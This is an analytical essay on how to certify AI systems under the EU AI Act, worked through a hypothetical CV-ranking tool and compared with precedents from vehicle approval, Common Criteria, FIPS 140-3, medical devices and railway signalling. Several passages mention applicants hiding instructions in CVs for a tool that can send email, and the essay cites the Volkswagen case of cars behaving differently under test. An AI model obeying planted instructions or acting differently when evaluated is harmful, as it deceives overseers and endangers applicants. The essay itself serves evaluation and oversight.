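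These duties are not part of conformity assessment, but they are enforceable. Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

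### The Safety and Security chapter

A provider can use the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55, but following it is not conclusive proof. The Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report that describes the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, and explains why the signatory considers the remaining risks acceptable.

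Samwald and colleagues' chapter defines "model" more broadly than the first view's name suggests. One model may have many versions, including some with different tools or safeguards. For risk assessment, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk. The report must describe the versions on the market and include the system prompt. The chapter therefore in effect includes some deployment configurations in the model assessment.

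Their rules on realistic testing go the same way. Signatories must try to bring out everything the model can do, for instance by improving the prompts, allowing more computation, fine-tuning the model or adding scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, call tools and work through a task in steps. They must at least match two conditions:

- the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the way the risk scenario describes
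- the expected context of use, with equivalent scaffolding or tools

For the second, the signatory looks at the products that it or others plan to build on the model. It also looks at known products built on similar models, unless it can rule out a similar use of its own model. If recruitment agents with web search and email were common, a signatory should therefore test its model with those tools. The evaluation would cover systemic risks such as manipulation or loss of control, but not whether the agent ranked accountants sensibly.

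The chapter also lets signatories reuse results. A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions when compared with a safe reference model. The signatory must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The new model must also have no known differences, such as in its tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially. The signatory then doesn't need independent external evaluators for that risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

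Since these comparisons are between single versions, a developer could in principle use them to compare a 4-bit version with the 16-bit original. A version with new tools would be harder to clear. One weakness is that the reference model need not have completed the full assessment. A model can also serve as the standard of safety if it went on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, provided that the signatory knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

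"Once" is also misleading, because a signatory must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Examples include further training, access to additional tools, more computation at run time, a serious incident, and a material change in the model's "use and/or integrations into AI systems". If the signatory makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It must generally also send an updated report every six months for its most capable models.

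Developers can act only on changes they know about. One employer switching on email in the CV tool won't materially change a model's overall risk, and the developer will probably never hear of it. The risk might change materially if thousands of firms did the same, and the chapter's duty to monitor models after release should help the developer notice.

### One third of the training compute

Downstream firms also modify models themselves, so the first view needs a rule for when the original assessment stops applying. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) provide one. A modifier becomes the provider of a new GPAI model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than one third of the original model's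 training compute.

The threshold for the 70-billion-parameter model is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the firm trains all the weights, *P* is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so the firm would need more than 5 trillion tokens of new training data to exceed the threshold. Fine-tuning on a million CVs of 1,000 tokens each would take about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one five-thousandth of the threshold.

If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. For this model, the lower figure is about 63 times below the true threshold, and training on about 79 billion tokens would reach it. Customers can therefore become model providers after much less training if the supplier doesn't disclose its training compute.

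A new prompt cannot reach the threshold, because only training counts. For ordinary GPAI models, the guidelines define training compute as the computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. A prompt changes no parameters, so even a month of server time spent testing prompts would add nothing to the total. A filter may have parameters of its own, but training it doesn't change the GPAI model's. For models with systemic risk, the guidelines also count work such as generating synthetic training data, but this wider measure is still a measure of training.

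The rule determines only who is responsible for the model. It doesn't affect the test for a substantial modification of the product, so the extra line in the nursing template could require a new assessment of the CV tool even if the model's paperwork didn't change. Defenders of the first view can accept this, since what the developer learned about the weights is still true. But it also means that following the model rules won't reveal when a prompt makes a product worse.

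Under the guidelines, the original developer's own changes never create a new model. The model's lifecycle begins with its main training run and includes everything the developer does to it afterwards, including quantization, and the assessment continues throughout. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion, calling such cases exceptional in its FAQ. It also accepts that training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Wang and colleagues make a similar complaint about model-level rules in general.

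### Components certified apart from their use

Engineers in other fields have long assessed parts before they knew what the finished product would be. A chip maker may design a microcontroller that could end up in brakes, steering or airbags. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, lets the chip maker develop it as a "safety element out of context". The chip maker writes down its assumptions about the eventual vehicle, such as the safety level the chip must support, and designs and tests the chip on that basis. It might also assume that a separate watchdog circuit will reset the chip if its program hangs.

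A brake manufacturer that buys the chip can use this evidence, but must first check every assumption against its own design. If the circuit board has no watchdog, the manufacturer has to add one, obtain a modified chip or show that the brakes are safe without a watchdog.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems in industry, has a similar arrangement. A supplier can claim that a component, called a "compliant item", conforms to stated parts of the standard, and must supply a safety manual with it. The manual identifies the exact hardware or software configuration, describes how the component can fail and sets out the constraints on its use. The integrator must respect those constraints and remains responsible for the safety of the whole system.

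This is probably the best precedent for the first view, but it supports the view only in part, because both standards require someone to check the component again in each product that uses it. A safety manual for the CV tool's model might state that the developer tested it at 16 and 8 bits, in English, with no access to email. The company would then know that its 4-bit service and its emailing tool set needed separate tests, and that it could rely on the developer's work for much of the rest.

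Parts of such a manual already exist. A Model Report must set out the assumptions about how customers will integrate the model, and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the argument for accepting the model's risks would no longer hold. But signatories send the report to the AI Office and publish at most a summary with sensitive material removed, so integrators, who could check the assumptions, may not see them.

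A language model is also harder to describe than a chip. A microcontroller has a specified function, and engineers can list most of the ways it fails and estimate how often. Wang and colleagues point out that evaluators of a system built for one task know what to measure and which inputs to expect, and can reproduce each other's results. Evaluators of a general-purpose model have none of these advantages. The model's developer can list the conditions it tested, but can be far less sure than a chip's engineers about which untested conditions matter.

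### What model evidence could do for the CV tool

Even if the supplier gives the company everything it has, the company must still meet each high-risk requirement for the tool as a whole.

| Requirement | What the supplier's evidence could cover | What the company would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Known weaknesses of the model, including bias | Assess the risks of ranking applicants with its own filters and tools |
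| Data | Origin and preparation of the training data | Assemble test CVs that resemble those of real applicants |
| Technical documentation | The model's architecture, development and versions | Describe the prompts, guardrails, tools and serving setup |
| Logging | Almost nothing | Record how the tool produced each ranking |
| Information for users and human oversight | Known limitations of the model | Write the instructions and design the recruiter's review |
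| Accuracy | General test scores | Measure the quality of rankings for each job family |
| Robustness | Results with reworded or hostile inputs | Repeat such tests with CVs and live web pages |
| Cybersecurity | Protection of the weights and resistance to common attacks | Secure the personnel records, web search and email |

The supplier's evidence is most valuable for the training data and the model's part of the documentation, because the company couldn't produce either by itself. The two would share the work on cybersecurity. The supplier can test whether the model tends to obey instructions hidden in a document, but only the company can establish what happens when an applicant hides such an instruction in a CV and the tool can send email.

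The first view is weakest on accuracy. No general benchmark measures how well the accounting template ranks accountants, and a developer couldn't have tested this in advance because the template didn't exist. The evidence could still save the company some work. If the supplier had found that the model gives lower scores to people with career breaks, the company would know to look for that effect first. That finding would be a reason to test the tool, but it couldn't replace the test result.

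A supplier could go further and test its model for recruitment, with sample prompts and realistic CVs. That would narrow the gap, and for a use as common as recruitment it might be worth the expense. But the supplier would have to choose prompts, filters and settings for the test, and the result would depend on those choices. Supporters of the second view therefore argue that model-level evidence can't support claims about a deployed product at all.

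## Second view: certify each exact configuration

Testers have to run a model with a particular prompt, filters and settings, and a customer's product will usually have different ones. On the second view, a test result is evidence only about the configuration that produced it, so a certificate should cover only that configuration and name it in full, from the model version and the wording of the prompt to the numerical precision. The maker of the CV tool would have to separately assess each of the 1,440 configurations it wanted to sell.

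### Why a result may stop at its own configuration

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make the most direct case. They write the behaviour *B* of a deployed system as

*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*),

where *M* is the model's weights, *S* is the "scaffolding" (prompt, memory, retrieval, user interface and tools) and *C* is the context, meaning the users, the task and the human oversight. In their example, two medical advice systems share the same weights. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies before it recommends anything. The systems behave differently although *M* is identical, so no test of *M* alone can tell them apart.

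This argument correctly shows that a claim about behaviour has to state *S* and *C*, but not that every change in *S* changes *B*. A new instruction about fonts, for example, might leave all of the CV tool's rankings as they were. The second view therefore needs to add a burden of proof, under which nobody may assume that the old result still holds until somebody has tested the new combination.

The notation also doesn't fit the CV tool exactly. An inference engine has no obvious place in it, and a 4-bit copy of the weights could count as the same *M* or as a new one. *C* is even harder to specify, because the company can't know how carefully each employer's recruiters will check the rankings. A certificate for an exact (*M*, *S*, *C*) would cover only one customer. In practice, a certificate under the second view has to fix *M* and *S* and state *C* as an assumption.

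Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested three models on 15 medical, legal and technical questions, each asked under four system prompts, which gave 180 transcripts. One prompt was plain, and the others told the model to ask clarifying questions, to propose a plan first, or to help the user verify the answer. Two outside raters, who couldn't see the prompts, scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on three properties. One was verification support, which means giving the user the assumptions and uncertainties needed to check an answer. The table gives the mean scores for this property on the 12 questions that left out important details.

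| Model | Plain | Clarify | Plan | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Claude's result is unsurprising, since the prompt asked for the very thing that the raters scored. GPT-4o's is more useful for the second view. The same prompt had no measurable effect on it, so a provider can't certify a prompt by itself any more than it can certify a model by itself. (The differences for Llama were not statistically significant.)

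The evidence is thin, though. Each cell is based on 12 transcripts, and GPT-4o ran at temperature zero while the other two models used their default settings. The paper also includes an example conversation, from outside the experiment, in which GPT-4o fully follows the verification prompt and scores a 2. None of the questions was about recruitment.

Evidence from a lower level, such as a test of the model alone, does not seem to give an upper bound in general on what a deployed system will achieve, although the paper suggests that it does. Claude scored 0.42 with the plain prompt and 2.00 with another, so a new configuration can do worse than the tested one or much better.

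Standard benchmarks would have missed this difference. Vishwarupe and colleagues had coders examine 16 of them, and none measured verification support. They propose a reporting template in which developers state the scaffolding, the context and the exact scope of each claim, with "not measured" as an acceptable entry. They say the template is not a checklist for certification, and they still consider model-level tests useful for claims about models. A certifier would also need a pass mark and a rule for what happens after the configuration changes.

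### Letting evidence lapse in parts

The obvious objection to the second view is that teams edit prompts several times a week, so the CV tool would hardly ever have a valid certificate if every edit voided it. Defenders reply that an edit does create a new configuration, but many of the old tests don't depend on the part that changed, so the company only has to repeat the rest.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a preprint by an independent researcher, turns this reply into a procedure. The name stands for Risk-Based Evaluability Design. Every piece of evidence gets an entry in a register, which pins the model, prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, safeguards and monitoring with which the testers obtained the result. The entry also gives the date, the owner, the uncertainty, a date for review and, if the organisation wants one, a hard expiry date. It then declares the components on which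 the result depends and how critical each one is. When somebody changes a component, a default table gives the consequence:

| Size of the change | Critical dependence | Relevant dependence | Peripheral dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | Stands | Stands |
| Minor | Retest | Review | Stands |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can't support new decisions until somebody reruns the test, though it may support the existing approval until a stated deadline. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim that relied on it goes back to "unresolved", which Srivastava does not allow anyone to treat as safe. An entry that declares no dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch, so a company gains nothing by leaving the field blank.

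No approval may outlast the hard expiry date of the evidence behind it. This makes sense even if nobody changes the configuration, because *C* keeps changing. For example, applicants may start writing their CVs with new software or learn a new way to hide instructions in them.

Srivastava also requires the organisation to fix the acceptable failure rate before testing. The claim counts as supported only if the upper confidence bound on the measured rate is no higher than that. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the bound at confidence level *c* is

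1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*).

At 95% confidence, bringing the bound below 10% takes 29 clean trials, below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. If the CV tool's maker wanted the 1% assurance separately for every configuration, it would need 299 × 1,440 = 430,560 clean runs. A computer could do that many runs, but testing accuracy also requires someone to decide the right ranking for each list, and no panel of recruiters could do so for that many.

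Srivastava applies the rules to an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds and has four entries in its register. A small prompt edit leaves all four intact. A minor change to the control on account data requires retesting one entry. A major change to the model invalidates one entry, requires a retest of another and a review of a third, and leaves the fourth intact. Srivastava says that nobody has validated the method, and the example shows only that the rules give definite answers.

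The table's weak point is the word "patch". Ignoring a small prompt edit is reasonable for the refund agent, because a check on the server blocks excessive refunds whatever the model writes. In the CV tool, the prompt produces the ranking, and one added line can push carers down the list. The company should therefore declare the prompt critical to every ranking test, so that even a patch leads to a review. The company would still decide what counts as a patch, and most of the savings depend on that decision.

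### From Security Target to certificate

IT security has the closest established practice. Under Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating IT products, the developer writes a Security Target, which sets out the requirements the product should meet, the threats it faces and the assumptions about its surroundings. It also defines the Target of Evaluation, which is the software, firmware or hardware that the evaluators will examine, together with its user guidance. The target may be a whole product or part of one. The evaluation does not cover anything else, even if it ships with the target.

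An operating system can run with many options on or off, and some combinations would violate the requirements. The guidance for the evaluated version therefore allows fewer choices than the ordinary manual. It may permit a single configuration, or several that do not differ in ways relevant to security, and every permitted configuration must meet the requirements.

So even this practice is less exact than the second view in its pure form. Engineers can often tell from a firewall's design which options matter. It is much harder to tell which words in a prompt matter without running it, and a strict defender of the second view would say the exception therefore shouldn't extend to language models.

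If the evaluation succeeds, a certification body issues the certificate and a report. Under EUCC, the EU's version of the scheme, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) provides for publishing the Security Target alongside each certificate. The report must list the evaluated components with their version numbers, the assumptions about installation, and the settings the testers used. A buyer can compare all this with its own installation. The AI Act's declaration of conformity, by contrast, needs only a name, a type and an unambiguous reference, so an employer that buys the CV tool may have nothing to compare.

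### Windows NT without a network

A certificate can be accurate but of little use to most buyers. In 1995 the US National Computer Security Center gave Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 a C2 rating under the American criteria that preceded Common Criteria. C2 required individual logins, control over who could open which files, and a record of security events. But the evaluators had examined the system on a stand-alone computer without networking. Organisations bought Windows NT largely to connect computers, so few of them ran the configuration that had been rated. Microsoft did not get a C2 rating that included networking until 1999, for Windows NT 4.0, a few months before Windows 2000 went on sale.

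The second view could encourage the same thing. The CV tool's maker could get a certificate most cheaply by submitting the version with no tools and the strictest guardrails, and then advertise a certified product to employers who want web search and email. Common Criteria warns developers not to present the evaluation of one part as an evaluation of the entire product, but a buyer has to read the Security Target to find out that only one part was evaluated.

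The AI Act probably offers better protection here. A provider has to assess the high-risk system it sells, so a declaration for the version without tools wouldn't entitle the company to sell the one that emails applicants. This protection works only if an authority can determine which version an employer is running.

### How evaluators sort changes

Common Criteria certificates have the same problem with updates as the CV tool would. *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the standard's development board (CCDB), describes how to handle an updated product. The product's developer compares the new version with the certified one, updates the evidence, runs its usual regression tests and writes an Impact Analysis Report. The certification authority then decides whether the change is minor or major.

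After a minor change, the authority adds the new version to the existing certificate's listing and publishes a short maintenance report. It can generally do this for up to two years after certification. After a major change, an independent laboratory re-evaluates the new version, reusing whatever results still apply, and the authority issues a new certificate. Later changes are measured against the newly certified version.

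Minor changes typically include correcting the wording of documents and changing the hardware underneath the product, if the interface stays the same. A change to the product's claimed security functions is major. A bug fix may be either. Several minor changes can add up to a major one. Srivastava's table leaves out this possibility, although the paper advises organisations to set their own limit.

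CCDB also points out that a change to many parts of a product may have no effect on assurance, while a change to a very small part may have far-reaching effects. This is a better guide for prompts than R-BED's division into patches, minor changes and major changes, which depends partly on size. But sorting changes this way takes more work, because assessors can't classify an edit by its length.

In the EU scheme, a minor change "does not adversely impact" the assurance in the certificate, and a major change "may" do so. A change with an uncertain effect is therefore major. Both definitions cover only adverse effects, whereas the AI Act's test for a substantial modification doesn't specify whether the effect must be adverse. If the CV tool's maker had to follow the European Commission's definitions, it would have to treat most prompt edits as major until it had tested them.

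National schemes follow the same pattern with small differences. According to CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025), Sweden's certification body works from a February 2024 version of the requirements and still offers two routes, maintenance and re-evaluation. IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance* explains that maintenance doesn't extend a certificate's validity in Japan, so a developer can't rely on an old evaluation indefinitely by making small updates. The EU scheme comes close to certifying the developer's procedures because, according to the copy of the rules at Lexaris, it also allows patches under a patch management process that the evaluators have assessed, if the certification includes one.

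None of this covers a product that stays the same while attackers improve. For that case, CCDB describes a separate re-assessment, in which the laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis on the unchanged product. The CV tool would need a similar re-assessment whenever a new way of manipulating language models became known.

### Tested and untested environments

The United States and Canada have stricter rules for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data and manage keys. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), US federal agencies that need encryption must use a validated module, and any other encryption counts as no protection under the programme. Each certificate names the module's version and the operating environments in which an accredited laboratory tested it.

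A software vendor can still move the module to another operating system and affirm on its own responsibility that the module still complies, if the new system is compatible and the vendor doesn't alter the source code. Modules validated for higher levels of physical security don't have this option. But the programme "makes no statement" about whether the module works correctly in an environment that the certificate doesn't list, and the module's published security policy must include a similar warning. Customers may move a module on the same terms, but they may not modify it.

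This arrangement would suit part of the CV tool's serving setup. The certificate could list the vLLM engine at 16 bits, and the company could affirm that the tool also works with SGLang. Employers who read the details would then know which claim had been tested. The arrangement wouldn't suit prompts, because it depends on the source code staying the same. A prompt determines what the product does, so it is more like the code than the computer it runs on.

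If the vendor wants the new environment on the certificate, the laboratory has to run the full set of regression tests there. When an update doesn't affect security, the laboratory goes through the complete list of requirements, identifies those the update touches and repeats only the tests for these. Any version or environment left out of the retest comes off the certificate unless the laboratory can justify keeping it.

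For hardware variants, NIST bases the amount of testing on how the devices differ. If two devices have hard drives that differ only in capacity, they need no further tests beyond proof that both exist. If they use different types of flash memory, they need a small selection of tests. If one has a hard disk and the other a solid-state drive, or if their processors differ, the laboratory must run the complete set. A similar table for language models would be useful, but creating it would require measurements to determine whether going from 16-bit to 8-bit precision is more like changing a disk's capacity or changing the processor.

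Exact certification can also discourage repairs, because the repaired module is no longer the one the laboratory tested. The programme therefore has a faster route for fixing publicly known vulnerabilities, and it can revoke the certificates of vendors that don't fix them. The CV tool would need a similar route. Without one, a company that found bias in its nursing template might lose its certificate by fixing it.

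### Replacing a filter in the CV tool

Suppose the CV tool's input filter uses fixed rules to remove names, photographs and dates of birth, but misses some names, so the company replaces the filter with a trained classifier. All three guardrail settings include this filter, so the change affects all 1,440 configurations, and on the strictest reading every certificate lapses.

Using Srivastava's table, the company would look at each piece of evidence separately. Replacing the whole filter is a major change. The dependencies below are assumptions, and the company would have had to declare and defend them beforehand.

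| Evidence | Dependence on the filter | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Share of names and birth dates removed | Critical | Invalid |
| Differences in shortlisting rates between groups | Critical | Invalid |
| Agreement with expert recruiters, by job family | Relevant | Retest |
| Resistance to instructions hidden in CVs | Relevant | Retest |
| Blocking of explanations that mention religion or pregnancy | Peripheral | Review |
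| Recruiters' success in spotting planted errors | Peripheral | Review |
| Limits on access to personnel records | None | Stands |
| Origin of the model's training data | None | Stands |

The company has to rerun four tests and have someone review two other results. It can keep another two as they are. If it had classified the replacement as a patch, the table would have required two reviews and no tests.

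The declared dependencies matter just as much. Suppose the new classifier removes employment dates as well as birth dates. The nursing template favours recent experience, so its rankings get worse without those dates, while the warehouse template's rankings don't change. The company finds this out if it has declared ranking accuracy "relevant" to the filter. If it had reasoned that the filter only hides personal details and declared the dependence "peripheral", the result would have gone to a reviewer, who might have approved it without running any tests.

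The company should finish the tests before it switches filters. Srivastava's "retest" status would let the new filter run temporarily on the basis of old accuracy results, but the filter is a control against discrimination, and replacing it could well be a substantial modification that needs a new assessment first. The company can keep the old filter in service until the tests are complete, because the existing evidence still applies to the old configuration, which has not changed.

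Under Common Criteria, an outside authority would decide whether the replacement was major, and under FIPS 140-3, an accredited laboratory would choose which tests to repeat. The maker of the CV tool assesses itself, so it would make both decisions, and it would also have written the list of dependencies.

Partial invalidation answers the objection about frequent edits, but it doesn't reduce the number of configurations. The company can test the filter's removal of names once, because the filter runs before the model. The other three tests involve the whole system, so the second view requires them in every configuration. One new filter would then require 3 × 1,440 = 4,320 reruns. If customers use only six configurations, the company could certify those, stop selling the other 1,434, and rerun only 18 tests.

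## Third view: certify a declared range of configurations

On the third view, one assessment should cover a set of configurations. The provider states in advance what may vary around the model and within what limits, and the assessor tests some members of the set. The provider may then sell any configuration within those limits, but needs a new assessment for anything outside them. A provider that instead certifies six configurations one by one has to turn away an employer who needs a seventh, or ask that employer to wait for more tests.

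### The case for a range

The maker of the CV tool sells a product with menus of options, so one declaration covering those options describes it better than six separate declarations would. Declaring a range also requires the company to consider what could go wrong with web search before the first employer switches it on, and it lets employers read the limits before buying.

The AI Act is compatible with certifying a declared range, because a change that the provider foresaw in its initial assessment is not a substantial modification. A declared range is one way to document such changes in advance, so a move from one configuration in the range to another is a foreseen change. The provider could number the range document and cite it in the declaration of conformity.

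The third view is stricter than the Act in one respect, because it requires a new assessment after any change outside the declared range, whatever the effect. This avoids arguments about effects but forces the company to reassess after some harmless changes. Every configuration the company sells must still meet the requirements, whether or not anyone has tested it.

The provider therefore needs a reason to believe something about configurations that nobody has run. Let *m*(*c*) be a measured property of configuration *c*, such as agreement with expert recruiters. The provider claims that *m*(*c*) is high enough for every *c* in the range, but has measured only a few. Its claim would be safe if it knew that

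|*m*(*c*) − *m*(*c*′)| ≤ *L* × *d*(*c*, *c*′),

where *d* is some distance between two configurations and *L* is a known constant. A good result with a comfortable margin would then cover all the near neighbours. Engineers know such quantities for many physical products. Nobody has a dependable one for prompts, and the number of changed words certainly won't do: deleting "not" from "do not penalise career breaks" reverses the instruction.

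Regulators in other industries approve whole families of products without testing every member. Their reasons for trusting the untested members vary, and some apply to language models better than others do.

### Cars: test two and calculate the rest

Under Regulation (EU) 2018/858, a manufacturer applies for approval of a vehicle type and divides the type into variants and versions. Passenger cars of one type share a manufacturer and the essential parts of the body structure. Variants differ in major features, such as the kind of engine or the number of driven axles, and versions of a variant differ in details such as engine power, permitted mass and number of seats. The manufacturer documents the combinations, a technical service carries out or supervises the tests, and a national authority grants the approval.

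The tests normally use a vehicle that represents the type. If the authority agrees, the manufacturer may instead submit one that combines the most unfavourable features for the test. For a brake test, that might be the heaviest version. Each car leaves the factory with a certificate that names its type, variant and version. To add a version later, the manufacturer applies for an extension, and the authority decides which further tests the new version needs.

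For carbon dioxide, the EU goes further and lets manufacturers calculate results for cars that nobody has tested. Its laboratory test is the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). Buyers of the same model can order different wheels, roofs and seats, which change the car's mass, air resistance and tyre resistance. The manufacturer groups such cars into an interpolation family, whose members share an engine, type of transmission and number of driven axles. It then tests vehicle H, which needs the most energy to complete the test cycle, and vehicle L, which needs the least.

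The energy that any other member needs follows from mechanics. At speed *v* and acceleration *a*, a car of mass *m* needs a driving force of

*F* = *f*₀ + *f*₁*v* + *f*₂*v*² + 1.03 *ma*,

where the three *f* values describe its resistance to motion and the factor 1.03 allows for rotating parts such as wheels. Adding up force times distance over the cycle, wherever the force is positive, gives the energy demand *E*. The manufacturer then places the car on a straight line between the two tested vehicles:

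CO₂ = CO₂(L) + *K* × [CO₂(H) − CO₂(L)], with *K* = [*E* − *E*(L)] / [*E*(H) − *E*(L)].

If L needs 11 megajoules and emits 130 grams per kilometre, and H needs 13 megajoules and emits 150, a car that needs 11.8 megajoules has *K* = 0.4 and an official figure of 138 grams. (The real procedure does this separately for each phase of the cycle.)

The calculation works because fuel use rises almost linearly with the energy the engine must deliver, and because the family excludes other differences that could affect the result. In the January 2020 text of the rules on EUR-Lex, vehicles of one emissions type must belong to one interpolation family and one "CO2 interpolation range". They also may not differ in any characteristic with a non-negligible influence on tailpipe emissions, such as the type and order of the catalysts. A manufacturer that wants a wide range can test a third vehicle, M, near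 the middle to check that the relationship is linear.

This kind of inference has already failed once because of software. In 2015, US regulators disclosed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory tests and fully control nitrogen oxide emissions only during them. The tested cars had the same engines and catalysts as those on the road but behaved differently. The EU has since added emissions tests in real driving. According to a 2023 amendment on EUR-Lex, these tests made a separate requirement about cold conditions redundant.

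Of the CV tool's settings, temperature is the most like energy demand, because it is a number and the probability of each answer changes smoothly with it above zero. The change is not linear, however. If the scores of two tokens differ by 1 and there are no other candidates, the software picks the lower-scoring one about 19% of the time at *T* = 0.7 and almost never near zero. Linear interpolation would predict nearly 10% at *T* = 0.35, but the true figure is about 5%. A provider that wanted to declare every temperature up to 0.7 would therefore need tests at several intermediate temperatures, the equivalent of several vehicles M, and would have to repeat them for each template.

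The prompts do not lie on a line, so there is no sense in which a nursing template is 40% of the way from warehouse work to accounting. Testing the least favourable configuration is more promising, but which configuration is worst depends on the property being tested. The least strict guardrail setting is probably the worst for discrimination, because it leaves the most personal information in the CV. The strictest may be the worst for accuracy if it also removes useful dates. Testers would have to search for the worst prompt wording by running the tool, and they could not be sure they had found it.

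### Medical devices: review a sample of the files

A hospital can order a CT scanner with different tables, tubes and consoles. The EU's medical device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (European Parliament and Council, 2017), calls this a configurable device. The manufacturer describes the possible configurations in its technical documentation, and they all share one device identifier. Each scanner also receives its own production identifier, much like a serial number.

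Under the same annex, a software modification needs a new device identifier if it changes the original performance, the safety or intended use, or the interpretation of data. Bug fixes, security patches and improvements in operating efficiency generally need only a new production identifier. By this test, the CV tool would need a new device identifier if a new line in the nursing template altered its rankings. An inference engine update would be harder to classify, because the annex counts a new operating platform as a major change and an improvement in operating efficiency as a minor one.

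But these are rules about names. A shared identifier is no evidence that all the configurations are safe, and the regulation warns that a device's presence in the database does not imply conformity. The evidence comes from a different procedure, in which the notified body reviews the manufacturer's files by sampling. MDCG's *Guidance on sampling of MDR Class IIa / Class IIb* (2019), from a group of member-state representatives, describes it for devices of medium risk:

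1. The notified body sorts the devices in the application. Class IIb devices, the riskier ones, go into narrow groups with similar purposes or technology, and class IIa devices into broader categories.
2. Before issuing the certificate, it reviews the full technical documentation of at least one representative device from each group or category.
3. While the certificate is valid, it reviews at least one more file each year and about 15% of the devices in each group in total.
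4. It chooses them partly by risk and novelty, records its reasons, and revises the plan if incidents or new devices give it cause.

A group of 40 devices would therefore yield six reviews over a five-year certificate. The 2019 text let notified bodies review as little as 5% in the first certification cycle, and QbD Group's *Revision of MDCG 2019-13 released* reports that a December 2024 revision changed only the footnote containing that allowance. In worked examples by Team-NB (2022), an association of notified bodies, the rate of review increases significantly in the second certificate cycle for groups with many devices.

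The sampling saves work only for the notified body, so this approach is less like the third view than it appears. The manufacturer must have complete documentation for every device in the group, and the notified body uses the sample to judge whether that documentation can be trusted. If the CV tool's maker followed the same rule, treating each configuration as a device, it would need 1,440 files, and an outside assessor would read 216 of them.

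Reviewers infer from tested variants to untested ones at the level of a single device, which may come in several variants or sizes that share one file. The reviewer checks how the manufacturer has dealt with the differences and whether every variant meets the requirements. A catheter maker might test the longest and thinnest size and explain why the shorter ones are stronger. The reviewer can judge that explanation because both sides understand how tubes bend and break. A provider could give a similar explanation for those of its filters that run before the model and do the same thing whichever template follows, but for the templates themselves it would have little to offer except test results.

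EU law also does not rely on sampling for the highest-risk medical devices. The notified body reviews the file of every class III device and of most class IIb implants, so it reviews a new heart valve's file even if the valve belongs to a well-studied group.

### Railways: three safety cases

European railway engineers build signalling systems from standard parts, although no two stations have the same track layout. The standard EN 50129 covers electronic signalling equipment and organises the evidence into three kinds of safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting documents, that a system is acceptably safe.

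A generic product safety case covers equipment that can serve many purposes, such as the computer inside an interlocking, the system that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes for two trains. The supplier shows how the computer detects its own faults and goes to a safe state. It also lists the conditions users must meet, such as those on temperature, maintenance or the time allowed between self-tests.

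A generic application safety case covers a class of uses. The supplier might show that the computer, with a particular set of software, correctly applies one country's signalling rules at any main-line station up to a certain size. Engineers later add data about each station's tracks, points and signals, so the case must also cover the method and tools they use to prepare that data.

A specific application safety case covers one installation. Engineers show that the data for this station are correct and that the installed equipment matches the design. For each condition from the two earlier cases, they either show that the station meets it or pass it on to the operator as a rule. An independent assessor reviews the argument.

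Because of the generic work, nobody has to prove again at each station that the computer is sound, but someone still checks each station's configuration before trains run. That check is manageable because the data have a fixed format and a definite meaning. If an engineer enters a signal in the table, the software treats it as a signal, and testers can compare every permitted route with the plan.

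The three levels would suit the CV tool well. The model and its serving setup would be the generic product, the tool with its templates and filters the generic application, and one employer's choices the specific application. A vendor with 300 customers would prepare 300 short specific cases, each of which could reuse the generic evidence. The weakness is that the model may not apply a setting as the employer intended, even when its meaning is obvious. If an employer marks "forklift licence" as essential, the model may still give it too much weight, or ignore it when the CV calls the licence by another name. The specific case would therefore need a test on realistic CVs, whereas the railway can check its routes against a table.

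### Change plans for AI medical devices

The closest precedent to AI software comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A manufacturer of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with the device. If the agency authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new submission. Congress created this option in section 515C of the federal law on medical devices, and the FDA stressed in a January 2025 webinar that it applies to all device types, with or without AI.

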